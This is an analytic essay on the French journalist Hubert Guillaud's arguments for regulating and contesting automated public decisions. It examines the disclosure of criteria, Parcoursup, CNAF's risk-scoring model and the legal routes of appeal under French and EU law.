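# Hubert Guillaud on regulating algorithms and contesting automated decisions

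## Guillaud's work and the case for regulating algorithmic decisions

Hubert Guillaud is a French journalist who writes about the computer systems that sort, score and price people, and about the rules those systems should follow. Benefit offices use them to calculate payments and choose whose files to check, schools and universities use them to rank applicants, and employers use them to draw up work schedules. Guillaud writes mostly from the point of view of people who receive a decision and have to find out how it was made or get it changed.

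Guillaud was editor-in-chief of InternetActu.net, an online magazine about digital technology, for many years. He also worked as an expert at Fing, a French digital technology think tank, where he took part in the 2017 programme Nos Systèmes ("Our Systems"). He now writes the site Dans les algorithmes ("Inside the algorithms"). In 2025 the Paris publisher La Fabrique published his book *Les algorithmes contre la société* ("Algorithms against society").

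Much of the site relays other people's work. In November 2026, for instance, Guillaud (2026), in *De la résistance des travailleurs de la tech contre l’oligarchie*, introduced three extracts from a book by JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine on labour organising in the technology industry. Pages like this show what he finds worth reading, but they are weak evidence of what he would endorse. His own positions are easier to find in his editorials and in two long interviews that preceded his book. Berthier (2021), the editor of the Belgian magazine *Agir par la culture*, interviewed him for *Une politique numérique de gauche est-elle possible ?*, and Souveraine Tech published the other interview as *Tous les rouages du numérique, du sol au plafond* (2022).

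### Automated decisions, scores and "systems"

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or that largely follows from its output. Suppose a benefits office receives new income data for a tenant. A program recalculates her housing aid, and the next month she gets 40 euros less, without any official having opened her file. This is an automated decision even if the arithmetic is simple enough for a clerk to do on paper.

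A score is a number a system gives a person to rank them, for example by presumed risk of error or fraud. The most familiar is the credit score. According to a book review in La Vie des idées (2024), private companies in the United States and many other countries compute a figure that supposedly describes a consumer's solvency, and banks check it before they grant a loan. A banker may still make the decision, but it counts as automated if the banker nearly always follows the score.

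Guillaud calls people subject to algorithmic decisions *les calculés*, the calculated. The term covers benefit claimants, school-leavers and delivery riders, who may have little in common except that somebody else's program assigns them a sum, a rank or a timetable.

Guillaud also tends to speak of "systems" and "calculation" where others speak of artificial intelligence, and his examples show why. He gave Berthier three: the recalculation of housing aid every three months, software that fits staff schedules to demand, and school-placement algorithms that ignore the order of pupils' preferences. The first and last need only fixed rules, not machine learning. A researcher who built a ranking of this kind for admissions to Sciences Po Bordeaux likewise disputes, in La Vie des idées (2021), that such "arithmetic" is neutral. A law limited to machine learning would miss many of the people subject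 to these calculations. Guillaud does think AI makes matters worse in one respect. In 2021 he described it as a project for making calculations incomprehensible to humans.

### The argument of the book

The general argument of *Les algorithmes contre la société* has three premises and a conclusion, and Guillaud had already defended most of it in the two interviews.

The first premise is that calculation now governs access to things people cannot easily do without: benefits, schooling, work, and the prices they pay or receive. Guillaud told Berthier that being offline used to shut people out of only the online world, but now also shuts them out of services in the physical city. On work and prices, he gave Souveraine Tech the example of meal delivery, where the platforms' algorithms measure riders' time and movements as finely as possible, pay per delivery has collapsed, and riders do not know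 what the customer paid.

The criteria inside these calculations are political choices. A welfare office that judges itself by how much it recovers in overpayments will look efficient when it recovers a lot. Guillaud would judge it by its generosity and by how many people it reaches, and by those measures the same office could look like a failure. The data can't determine which measure to use, and refining the formula doesn't settle the matter either. He mentions proposals to correct a pupil's average by comparing it with the class average, so that it reflects the pupil's level more justly. He fears that adjustments like this accumulate without producing any justice, while the political argument shrinks to a dispute about the formula. In the 2022 interview, he says that calculating systems "have objectives, but are not objective". He is summarising the researcher Kate Crawford's *Contre-atlas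 de l'intelligence artificielle* there, so the thought is at least partly hers.

The third premise is that errors and burdens fall most heavily on people with little power. Guillaud's main case is the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused some 26,000 families of fraud. He attributes the damage to services sharing files, which makes one office's decision another's input and lets a wrong flag spread. His account of the growing exchange of files between French services relies on the sociologist Vincent Dubois. But his housing-aid example involves a burden without any error. Someone who depends on 150 or 200 euros a month to pay the rent wants to know what will arrive next spring, and a quarterly recalculation can make that unpredictable even if it is always correct.

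So society must have a say in the rules. In 2021 Guillaud suggested some specific ones. Offices should calculate entitlements once a year, using whichever reference period favours the recipient most. Police and social services should have no access to children's school files. The state might even work out how many counter clerks the population needs, as it does with doctors.

The argument depends most on the second premise. Somebody who accepted only the first and third could reply that the programs have bugs and that engineers should fix them. Fixing the bugs is not enough because the criteria are choices. A defender of the present system might answer that parliament already made those choices on society's behalf when it wrote the benefit rules. The housing-aid case is Guillaud's best reply, though he does not present it as one. How often a program recalculates decides whether a tenant can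 plan her year, even though it looks like a setting that can be left to technicians.

### Austerity before code

Guillaud puts most of the blame on cost-cutting and little on bad programming. He was already writing on this theme in February 2018, in an InternetActu article titled "L'austérité est un algorithme" ("Austerity is an algorithm"). A text on the website of ANAS, the French association of social workers, cites the article. Three years later he told Berthier that automation advances under an austerity policy hostile to both the civil service and citizens, and that its main purpose is to reduce the number of beneficiaries.

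As evidence, Guillaud compares benefit fraud in France, which he puts at between 1 and 10 billion euros, with tax fraud, which he puts at 100 billion or more. Yet checks on claimants have intensified while tax inspection has, if anything, declined, and since 2016 the courts have convicted more people of benefit fraud than of tax fraud. The charity Secours catholique estimates that, on average, about 30% of people eligible for benefits do not claim them. Guillaud asks why nobody builds systems to help people claim what they are owed.

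In 2022 he made the same point about France's family allowance fund, CNAF, whose local offices also assign families a risk score. He drew on a report by the association Changer de Cap, which counted 32 million checks in 2020 and found that a change in income of 50 or 100 euros could trigger one. In three-quarters of the cases the association observed, the family temporarily lost all its payments, including those that were not being checked. That share may not hold for all checks.

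The contrast between the two kinds of fraud shows which kind the state targets with its tools, but not whether the tools are accurate. For Guillaud, accuracy would be little reassurance, since a flawless program meant to cut the benefit rolls would cut them faster. His claim about purpose is harder to establish. His figures are also consistent with an administration that has no particular hostility to the poor and automated the easy checks first, because benefit records are standardised and already in public databases, while hidden assets are not.

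His diagnosis also contains a tension. If the trouble lies in the objectives, different objectives would fix it, as his question about helping people claim suggests. But in the same interview he calls digital technology porous by nature, and holds that tools which serve capital cannot transform the school or the hospital. If that is right, new objectives will not be enough, and the remedy is to keep computers out of some areas altogether. Guillaud wants both a digital technology that serves assistance instead of constraint and areas that computing may not enter, though he admits that it is difficult to know which ones.

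Guillaud does not expect much from law alone. French law allows the police to use facial recognition only in cases of "absolute necessity", but according to StreetPress reporting he cites, they use it more than 1,000 times a day, mostly in ordinary identity checks. He told Berthier that technical limits are too easy to get around, that budget cuts usually hit staff before equipment, and that ethical evaluations have trouble measuring effects on civil liberties. Prohibition is the one approach nobody has tried much.

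Guillaud was wary even of disclosure. He feared that explanations would be too partial to answer anything, and that no one could follow the disclosures because the calculation keeps changing. But he ended the interview by asking for simple, clear rules, beginning with the explainability of decisions, which means that someone can give the person concerned an intelligible account of the result. He added that such rules would come only from a left-wing political programme. A year later, he proposed a more general obligation to Souveraine Tech, modelled on pharmaceuticals, under which a technology company would have to show that its product does no harm before deploying it. At present, citizens have to prove the harm afterwards, and by the time regulators take an interest, the company has moved on.

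### Is the official any fairer?

An obvious objection is that people are arbitrary too. Two clerks can treat identical files differently, and a claimant who knows somebody at the counter may do better than one who does not, whereas a program applies the same rule to every file. Some social services have introduced automated procedures to offset the prejudices of individual caseworkers. Whether AI or a civil servant decides more fairly is a live question in public administration, and it is the subject of ULaval Nouvelles' *Qui prend la décision la plus équitable* (2025). Public bodies hope AI will make decisions more objective, faster and more efficient, according to the publisher's description of Jacob (2025), in *Quand l’algorithme décide*, but the systems have also produced errors and fed discrimination in many countries.

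In a 2021 interview, Guillaud says that France's use of automation does not deliver the neutrality and impartiality people expect. He argues that the administration introduces it primarily to reduce the number of beneficiaries, and that its methods often lack scientific objectivity and often rely on wrong or incomplete information.

Guillaud's reply applies to existing systems but doesn't answer the objection in principle, since a consistent program with clean data and a decent purpose would escape all of his criticisms. He also doesn't compare the error rates of programs and clerks, which one would need to know to judge a given case. He can say that their mistakes spread differently. A prejudiced clerk harms the people he deals with, while a bad rule in a program affects everyone it applies to, and linked databases pass the result on to other services.

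Still, the objection applies less to Guillaud than it seems to, because he is not defending the clerk's discretion. An entitlement that lasts a year and is based on the most favourable period is a consistent rule that a computer could apply perfectly well. Now that the counter is gone, he misses dialogue with someone who will listen and answer, and one can want that without wanting officials to decide as they please.

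### Between the enthusiasts and the opponents

In 2021 Guillaud was fairly close to the outright opponents of digital technology. He cited with approval *Contre l'alternumérisme*, in which Julia Laïnae and Nicolas Alep deny that citizens can ever reclaim digital tools. He called the search for an alternative, better-regulated digital world a reformism that had changed nothing. A year later he said that digital technology was here to stay, though we would have to ask what we should do without.

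By September 2026, when he reviewed a book by Irénée Régnauld, Guillaud was keeping his distance from both camps. Régnauld co-founded Le Mouton numérique, an association critical of technology. His book, *La sommation technologique* (2026), maps the French technology world and its critics and ends with a call for "technical democracy". In his review, *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, Guillaud (2026) praised the book for rejecting the simplifications of both right and left, and for getting past the powerlessness that both sides encourage. He devoted a separate section to the opponents' drift into moralism.

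Guillaud is much harder on the enthusiasts, whom he portrays through Régnauld as business leaders and investors who dislike regulation and favor surveillance. But he also relays Régnauld's explanation that the French state already had a culture of files, growing police powers and a habit of hunting the poor, and that technology firms found a market there. This explanation does not treat computers as authoritarian by nature. It agrees with the part of Guillaud's own thinking that blames purposes and institutions, but fits less well with what he had said in 2021 about the nature of the tools.

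Guillaud (2026) was less even-handed a month after the review, in *IA : un conflit de classe*, an editorial in his own name. He described AI as the ideology of the upper classes, with its supporters at the top of society and its opponents at the bottom, though he concedes in the first line that his reading of the world is sometimes a bit binary. He bases this claim largely on what he has noticed in his own circles, and some of the evidence he adds counts against it. He quotes the activist Saul Levin, who says the fight over data centres sets the top against the bottom, next to a Gallup survey in which opposition to data centres does not vary significantly with income or education. Levin's "top" may be too small a group to show up in a survey. In that case he could still be right, but nearly everybody would be at the bottom, and the survey would not support the idea that attitudes to AI follow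 social class.

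## What should be disclosed: code, criteria and explanations

When Guillaud asked for explainable decisions in 2021, he was returning to a subject he had worked on in detail at Fing. The think tank's programme Nos Systèmes, which the French government's modernisation office supported, looked for ways to make technical systems intelligible to the people they calculate. Guillaud and Marcou (2017), in *Rendre la complexité intelligible ou de la régulation des algorithmes*, presented the first year's results as five proposals:

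- **Mediation:** operators organise a human dialogue with the people their systems affect, and have to reply to them.
- **Explainability:** operators tell people that a system has calculated them, what it took into account and what it is for.
- **Playability** (*jouabilité*): people can change the settings of a system and watch what happens.
- **Symmetry:** the calculated see the same information about their treatment as those who calculate them.
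- **Justiciability:** despite the legal name, this is mostly encouragement of good practice, such as open research, open data and protection for whistleblowers.

Thierry Marcou, Guillaud's colleague at Fing, co-signed all of this. Many of the slides quote other people, so not every line is Guillaud's own view.

### Notices, purposes and simulators

The simplest demand is for a notice that reads "you have been calculated". Guillaud and Marcou wanted one on any price set by an algorithm and on any decision a program makes by calculation or by lot. A notice doesn't explain the calculation, but people can't ask about a calculation they don't know took place. In *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), the Défenseur des droits, a public ombudsman, reported that it still received few complaints about algorithms. It said that people dispute the result rather than the process because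 they can't see the process directly.

After the notice, the operator should disclose the data, the parameters and what it has asked the system to optimise. Google and Facebook already let users see the categories in their profiles. Guillaud and Marcou thought this was not enough, because a user who sees that she is listed under "gardening" still doesn't know what the company wants the calculation to achieve. They called explainability non-negotiable because society cannot discuss a system if nobody can explain it.

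They also asserted that explaining a system does not make it perform worse. Their only support was a quotation from the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia about machines not choosing their own goals, which does not support that claim.

Where the code is private, the fallback is playability, which means letting people test the system themselves. Travellers already learn something about rail and air fares by trying different dates, and a test space would let people do the same with other systems. Guillaud and Marcou took this reasoning from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who holds that you don't really know what a model does until you can interact with it. They were wary of fake playability, and dismissed a simulator for the university admissions site APB as procedural and no help to anyone.

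But they also cited, with apparent approval, a finding that people trust algorithms more when they can adjust the variables, even variables that have no effect on the model. That is a reason to be suspicious of playability, because controls that do nothing can reassure people without informing them.

An institution can disclose four different things. Suppose a degree course has rejected a school-leaver. The university could publish its source code, which would let a programmer check that the software does what the university claims. It could publish the criteria and weights, for example that the mathematics mark counts double. It could state its purpose, which might be to admit those most likely to pass the first year or to widen the intake. Or it could give the applicant her own result: the marks it used, the total she reached and the total of the last person admitted. The code would be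 of little use to her for spotting a mistake in her file, which requires her own result, or for arguing that the course selects people badly, which requires the purpose and the weights.

### Why symmetry and not transparency

Guillaud and Marcou wrote that the answer to opacity is "not transparency, but symmetry". They were mainly rejecting the opening of code. They quoted the researcher danah boyd, who calls algorithmic transparency a false hope that obscures the politics involved, and repeated Guillaud's 2016 question about who could audit such systems even if they were open.

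The case for symmetry starts from the gap between companies and their users. Guillaud had argued in 2014 that giving people their data back would not make them equal to the companies using it, because the companies know how to process data and the users never even learn the results. Guillaud and Marcou therefore asked for access to the processing itself, including the statistics an operator infers about a person. They also cited the sociologist Dominique Cardon's complaint that we do not know who we have been compared to.

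Taken literally, symmetry requires more than publishing code. A fraud-scoring program's code doesn't show how often its alerts are wrong, but the office running it may well know. A ranking program's code doesn't show who came just above a refused applicant. Giving her everything the office knows about that would expose other people's files, so in practice she could have only totals and distributions. Equal information also doesn't make people equally able to use it, as Guillaud said of data in 2014. In 2017 the programme had not yet tested symmetry on a working system, and listed this as a task for its second year.

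The same realism about code explains why Guillaud and Marcou did not want to require all systems to be auditable. They expected such a requirement to conflict with intellectual property, and preferred compensation or tax incentives for companies that open their systems. This view concerned private companies, and they expressly excepted public algorithms when they warned that auditability might remain unachievable. Even for companies the incentive looks weak, since a firm that profits from keeping its system closed has the least reason to take the tax break.

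### What French law requires

The programme could build on existing law. Under a decree of 14 March 2017, which applies the 2016 Digital Republic Act, a person who receives an individual decision based on algorithmic processing can ask the administration for four things, in intelligible form:

1. how far, and in what way, the processing contributed to the decision;
2. the data processed and their sources;
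3. the parameters and, where there are any, their weights, as applied to the person's situation;
4. the operations the processing carried out.

The administration may withhold anything whose disclosure would breach a secret protected by law. Guillaud and Marcou saw the beginnings of a general right of access to processing in these rules and in the new European data protection regulation, whose Article 22 covers automated decisions.

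The list covers a person's own result and the weights well. It leaves out any comparison with other people and the system's purpose, which Guillaud and Marcou wanted disclosed for every system. The law does provide for the notice they wanted, since the decision must mention that it is based on an algorithm. Administrations with more than 50 full-time staff must also publish the rules defining their main algorithmic processing, and anyone may request source code as an administrative document.

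Administrations have been slow to comply. In *Ethique et responsabilité des algorithmes publics* (2019), students at ENA, the civil service school, concluded that administrations had yet to adopt the new rules fully. Five years later the Défenseur des droits reported that several observers doubted whether the duty to publish rules had any effect, and that some called it a dead letter, with a few exceptions. The law voids a decision that lacks the required notice but sets no penalty for failing to publish. The Défenseur recommended adding one, along with a national count of which administrations comply.

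There is no official count, so volunteers compile their own inventory. Soizic Pénicaud co-founded the Observatoire des algorithmes publics in November 2024 and testified to a parliamentary inquiry in March 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2026), the group had listed 120 systems and found budget information for 14 of them. The Dutch inventory lists 1,384. Nobody knows how many systems there are to list, so the French figure cannot be read as a compliance rate. Pénicaud stressed that the inventory was not meant to be exhaustive and that the most critical systems are often the least published. Despite its length, the Dutch inventory did not prevent a new scandal over a predictive system.

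### The test case of university admissions

Guillaud and Marcou called APB a textbook case of a public algorithm. France used this admissions site until Parcoursup replaced it in 2018. Farchy and Méadel (2018) recalled in *Le dispositif Parcoursup ne résout rien* that, for non-selective courses, APB ranked applicants on the only three criteria the education code allowed, including their school district and the order of their preferences. When objective criteria could not separate applicants, APB drew lots, according to an Assemblée nationale report.

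In Parcoursup, a committee for each course ranks the applicants, and a national program then turns the rankings into daily offers. The ministry told the Assemblée nationale that it had published the national program's code on 21 May 2018, just before the first offers went out, and called this level of transparency unprecedented.

The code does reveal some political choices. Mathieu (2022), a computer scientist who helped design the national algorithm, gives the example of a course that may take at most 4% of candidates from outside its district and must take at least 25% scholarship holders. These quotas can conflict, and an amendment gave priority to the scholarship quota. When both quotas are binding, the program first moves up a scholarship holder from the district. If there is none, it takes any scholarship holder, and if there are no scholarship holders left, it takes another candidate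 from the district.

People can argue about a rule like that once they know it. In October 2026, for example, researchers at the Institut des politiques publiques criticised how the quotas work. RTL's *Parcoursup* (2026) reports that some courses miss their quotas while certain candidates receive "excessive priority". The researchers proposed applying the quotas as admissions proceed, taking account of the offers made and the replies.

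But an applicant usually wants to know why a particular course ranked her where it did, and the national code only uses that ranking as an input. AEF info's *Le secret des délibérations du jury ne doit pas s'opposer à l'information* (2019) relayed complaints that committees in popular courses were sorting thousands of files automatically with weights they did not publish. The law exempts this stage from the ordinary disclosure rules to protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. Paul Mathonnet, lawyer for the student union UNEF, replied in AEF info's *QPC Parcoursup* (2020) that setting up a formula is not part of deliberating, so disclosing it would not breach that secrecy. This seems right for a formula fixed before anyone opens a file, but is less clear when a committee adjusts its weights after seeing the ranking they produce.

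Proust (2022) recounts in *Parcoursup, désincarnation et bataille juridique* that in July 2020 the Conseil d'État rejected UNEF's request to make several universities hand over their algorithms. But the Conseil constitutionnel held that each institution must issue a report after the procedure, accounting for its criteria and indicating how far it used algorithms. The ministry later told the Assemblée nationale that a decree of February 2021 made it compulsory to publish this report on Parcoursup. Refused candidates can also ask for the criteria and the reasons for the decision.

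A list of criteria can omit an important one. The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, found that in 2019 up to 20% of the committees for the most oversubscribed non-selective courses had considered an applicant's lycée. Almost no course mentions this on its Parcoursup page, according to Le Monde's *Quels sont les critères de sélection de Parcoursup* (2023). In the same article, Marie-Paule Couto, a sociologist who chairs one of these committees, says that even she has trouble understanding how the site calculates some of its indicators.

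Applicants learn rather little from criteria disclosed without their weights. The designer of the Sciences Po Bordeaux ranking, writing in La Vie des idées, argues that the choice of parameters can reopen selective courses to pupils from working-class families. The same criteria with other weights would presumably keep them out. News Tank's *Parcoursup Continuer a ameliorer la transparence des criteres de classement* (2024) reported that Parcoursup's own ethics committee was still asking for more openness about the quantitative criteria.

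In autumn 2026 the dispute led to street protests. *Algorithmes « discriminatoires », système « opaque et hypocrite »* (Carbonnet, 2026) reports that, with 400 to 500 schools blockaded, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu asked ministers for more transparency on Parcoursup. *Les lycéens ont gagné* (Boero, 2026) reports that on 26 October the government announced that a new system would replace Parcoursup for 2028 and that candidates would receive clear explanations of refusals from 2027. If those explanations include the weights, they would be much closer to what Guillaud and Marcou wanted in 2017 than another release of code.

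### Explain the black box, or do without it

Universities could readily publish their formulas because people wrote them, but a system that has learned its rules from data may be too complex for anyone to follow. On 27 November 2026, Guillaud (2026) addressed this problem in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* by relaying an article by the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, which he called a very good clarification. Kayser-Bril draws on the statistician Cynthia Rudin, so the argument reached Guillaud second-hand, though he clearly approves of it.

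The argument is that explanations of a black box are either always right, in which case it is no longer a black box, or sometimes wrong, in which case nobody can trust them. Operators should therefore use interpretable models instead, which have few enough criteria and parameters for a person to read the whole reasoning. Kayser-Bril suggests that legislators could require interpretable models, at least where they perform as well as black boxes.

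Even explanations that are always correct may not reveal how a model works. Suppose an office tells a claimant that the system would not have flagged her if her declared income had been 50 euros lower. The office can verify this by running the program again, and any statement verified this way is true. But the claimant learns only the effect of one change to her file, and the office chose which change to mention.

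"Black box" also has two meanings. The Défenseur des droits distinguishes a system whose owner keeps the code closed from one that is too complex to understand. The dilemma concerns only complexity, but an owner may understand its program perfectly and still keep its code closed. Pénicaud told the Assemblée nationale that CNAF's risk score, for example, is a simple logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted characteristics to estimate a probability. A duty to use interpretable models might change nothing for the families it scores, because they lack access to the formula.

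The Défenseur judges information useful when it helps people understand a decision and equips them to contest it, and an explanation that is sometimes wrong can still do both. For example, if the office writes that it counted 1,400 euros of income and the claimant earned 1,100, she has grounds for an appeal, whether or not income was the deciding factor in her score.

Still, Kayser-Bril has a point, because the claimant cannot tell whether her explanation is one of the wrong ones. If it is, she may spend weeks correcting a figure that made no difference, and lose. An imperfect explanation helps her reliably only if the office is bound by the reason it gave, so that refuting the reason overturns the decision. Otherwise the office can simply give another reason.

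The case for interpretable models is therefore stronger than the dilemma that introduces it. Decisions about benefits or admissions mostly use a limited number of fields in a file, so it is reasonable to try a readable model before an obscure one. Much depends on who judges whether the two perform equally well, and by what measure, because an operator that wants a black box can always find some measure on which it scores slightly better. Guillaud proposed in 2022 that companies prove their products harmless before deployment. He does not connect this proposal to the choice of model, but it suggests that operators could be required to show that they tried a simple model and how much worse it performed. A readable model can still be unjust, for example if it subtracts points from applicants because of the lycée they attended.

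French public law already tends in this direction. In 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel ruled that an individual administrative decision cannot be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and validation of those responsible. The 2017 decree goes further in effect, because it entitles people to the weights. The jurist Winston Maxwell, whom the Défenseur cites, thinks explanation methods can recover only approximate weights from a learned model. If he is right, an administration that uses such a model may be unable to comply with the decree, even where the model only assists an official.

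Guillaud has changed his view of how to obtain disclosure more than his view of what should be disclosed. In 2017, purposes and criteria mattered more to him than code, and nothing he has written since reverses that. But he and Marcou hoped that openness might bring companies new business. In the interviews before his 2025 book, he had less faith in explanations and wanted to put the burden of proof on companies. By 2026 he was applauding a journalist's argument for legal limits on the models themselves. The journalist thinks the market rewards opacity because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions. The same article attacks specialists who study users' psychology to make black boxes inspire trust. That criticism would also apply to the 2017 remark about adjustable variables with no effect.

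### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies object that disclosure gives away what they sell. Symmetry partly avoids this objection, since a lender can tell a customer which of her data lowered her score, and by how much, without handing over its software. But the weights may be the valuable part, and enough customers comparing their results could reconstruct them.

The objection is much weaker for public decisions. Under the case law of the Conseil d'État, the administration needs a supplier's consent to release code that the supplier owns. But the administration chose the supplier and could have made disclosure a condition of the contract. Pénicaud suggested exploring a requirement that vendors supply their source code. In response to officials who cite cybersecurity, she pointed to the British view that it is better to patch an algorithm than to refuse to publish it.

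The objection that disclosure would help people game the system is harder to dismiss. The commission on access to administrative documents, Cada, refused to release the variables and weights of CNAF's current risk model, reasoning that people could use them to escape checks. It allowed the release of variables from models no longer in use. These decisions protect the checks and let researchers study how CNAF used to choose its targets, but a family under inspection today learns nothing from them about its own case.

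The risk of gaming depends on the criterion. If a course announces that mathematics counts double, some pupils will work harder at mathematics, which is presumably what the course wants. Schools might also inflate their marks, and Parcoursup's ethics committee has recommended standardised tests to make marking more uniform. A fraud model is easier to game when it relies on what claimants declare than when the office gets the figure directly from an employer. Guillaud and Marcou argued that the best response to people who try to get around a system is to understand why they do it. That is good advice for a transport company whose passengers exploit a fare rule, but a benefits office facing organised fraud will need to do more. It could withhold the exact thresholds while they are in use and still publish the model's purpose, the list of data it uses and the share of checks that find nothing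 wrong, since a fraudster could not learn from these which figure to change.

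## How people and associations can contest an automated decision

An explanation helps a claimant little unless she can take it to someone with the power to change the result. In 2017 Guillaud and Marcou put this problem first among their proposals. On one slide, they argue that technical systems are never responsible because nobody can reach them. They credit Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies algorithmic accountability, so the idea is at least partly his.

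### Someone who has to answer

Guillaud and Marcou quoted Bénédicte Roullier, an official at the government's modernisation office, who said that users want a dialogue because their questions are often complex and it takes a human to understand them. Guillaud and Marcou therefore wanted operators to provide more than a contact address: a mediation team with a duty to reply and a committed response time. They said every system should at least have an alert button, meaning contact details, a way to stop the process, and a person who answers within a stated time.

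They also asked what share of a project's budget goes to mediation, and imagined a label that would grade projects at 1, 5, 20 or 50%. Automation brings economies of scale, so some of the savings could pay for people who deal with the consequences. But a budget share is a poor measure of how much help people get, because a call centre can use up a fifth of the money without employing anyone who has the authority to correct a file.

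Guillaud and Marcou's principle was that every extension of calculation requires an extension of the rights that go with it. They listed rights of reply, correction, deletion, contestation and compensation, and suggested grading operators on a scale of responsibility:

- **Level 0:** there is no help, or people struggle to find any.
- **Level 1:** people can contact someone, but only outside the system, by email, telephone or alert button.
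- **Level 2:** the system offers self-service help.
- **Level 3:** replies are personalised.
- **Level 4:** the operator organises mediation and has to reply.
- **Level 5:** staff go and answer users even outside the system.
- **Level 6:** people can contest a result, have it modified and receive compensation.

In an invented example, a benefits office records a single mother's October wages twice. The mistake gives her file a high score, so the office suspends her payments while it checks her file. At level 0, she can't find anybody to tell, and waits. At level 1, she reaches a call centre, where someone takes a message that nobody has to answer. At level 4, a mediator must reply to her and finds the duplicate entry, but the office doesn't have to resume the payments. At level 6, she can contest the result, make the office correct her wage record, and claim back the bank charges she paid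 when her rent payment bounced.

The right to contest comes last on the scale, as the final refinement of good service, but it matters more to this claimant than everything below it. Under French law, she can appeal against a decision to recover an overpayment however bad the office's service is, first within the administration and then in court. Mediation would mainly save time, since a mediator could delete a duplicate entry long before a court heard the case.

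### When the law requires a human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the nearest thing in European law to level 6. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

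The word "solely" weakens this protection, because an operator can say that a human decided if an official signs off on the result. The EU Court of Justice limited this defence in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number. The Court held that calculating the number is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the person would be left without protection, because the company that calculated the score would have taken no decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

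In February 2025 the Court ruled that such a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company could not simply give her a complex formula, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

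Borrowers have had a broader right since 20 November 2026, when the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit began to apply. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing, the consumer can obtain human intervention, which means a clear explanation (including the logic and risks of the processing), a chance to give her own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. "Involves" is much easier to satisfy than "solely", so the right still applies when a banker signs the decision at the end. The lender may still refuse after the review. The directive covers only consumer credit, so it doesn't help someone who gets a bad score from a benefits office.

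### What an appeal cannot reach

All these rights depend on a person noticing that something has happened to her. The family allowance fund CNAF calculates more than 13 million scores every month, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). Most of the people scored never hear about it. Even a claimant who spends weeks collecting documents for an inspector because of her score has no decision to appeal if the inspector finds that the office paid her correctly.

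If the inspector finds an overpayment, the claimant can dispute the amount. If she wins, the office corrects her file, but the next month the program applies the same weights to everybody, including her. To change the weights, someone has to challenge the rule itself, which requires knowing the rule and paying a lawyer. Few claimants could do this alone, and the money at stake in any one file would rarely justify the cost.

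### How the CNAF score works

La Quadrature du Net, an association that defends digital rights, wanted to learn the rule, so it asked the fund for the complete list of variables and the weight of each (La Quadrature du Net, 2022). Cada had allowed the release of retired models only, so the fund handed over parts of the old source code in 2023. La Quadrature du Net published its analysis that November.

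CNAF has used a score to choose which files to check since 2010. Each household characteristic has a coefficient, which is positive if the characteristic goes with a higher risk of overpayment and negative if it goes with a lower one. In the version that La Quadrature du Net analysed, the coefficients ran from −0.81 to +0.89, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale. The system adds up the coefficients and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. La Quadrature du Net reports that low income, unemployment, the minimum income benefit and disability benefits all raise the score. Amnesty International's *France* (2024) described the system as treating people in poverty with suspicion.

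The fund later published the weights of the 2018 model, which it used from late 2019 until January 2026. CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018* gives them as odds ratios. Each ratio shows how much a characteristic multiplies the odds of an overpayment of at least 600 euros running over at least six months. The odds are the chance that such an overpayment happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

Suppose two households are identical except that one is a couple with children, which has a weight of 1, and the other is a single-parent family, which has a weight of 1.7. If the model puts the couple's risk at 10%, their odds are 0.10 divided by 0.90, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 1.7 gives the single parent odds of about 0.19, which corresponds to a risk of 16%. The single parent moves up the list without having done anything differently. Nationality is weighted in a similar way, at 1 if the person responsible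 for the file is French and 1.6 if she comes from outside the European Union.

These weights reflect real differences in the sample. Large overpayments turned up in 18.7% of single-parent files and 6.6% of files for couples with children. The table also complicates what La Quadrature du Net said about disability, because most recipients of the disabled adults' allowance in the 2018 sample had their payments calculated from quarterly income, which halved their odds. Households with modest earnings had a weight of 1.4, compared with 1 for those with no earnings and 0.3 for the best paid, so risk did not simply rise with poverty.

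The largest weight in the table, 3.3, applied to households with a legal dispute on file in the previous twelve months. These disputes may have included cases the fund brought itself, but if they also included claimants' appeals, contesting one decision made a household more likely to face another check.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

In 2024 the associations asked CNAF's director to withdraw the decision to use the score. The director did not reply, which counts as a refusal under French law. In October, 15 organisations challenged that refusal before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. This route avoids the weakness of the individual appeal because it targets the scoring system and does not depend on an error in anyone's file. In the application, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, the organisations argue that the processing is disproportionate,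 breaches Article 22, discriminates directly and indirectly, and has no legal basis.

The fund stopped using the 2018 model in January 2026 and published the new model's code on 15 January. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) defends the new model. The score is meant to detect mistakes in declarations, most of which are not fraud. Only 7% of the checks it triggers find fraud. The fund built the model from 12,000 randomly selected files it had checked. It excluded sex, address, nationality and earlier disputes, and kept other sensitive variables only where benefit rules could explain their link with overpayments. Scoring accounted for 166,000 of the 31.5 million checks in 2024, less than 1%.

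That percentage is less reassuring than it seems, because 92% of the 31.5 million were automatic corrections based on data from other bodies. The score triggered 46% of inspectors' on-the-spot checks, the most intrusive kind. CNAF expects its inspectors to spend more of their time on these checks, now that pre-filled income declarations prevent many mistakes.

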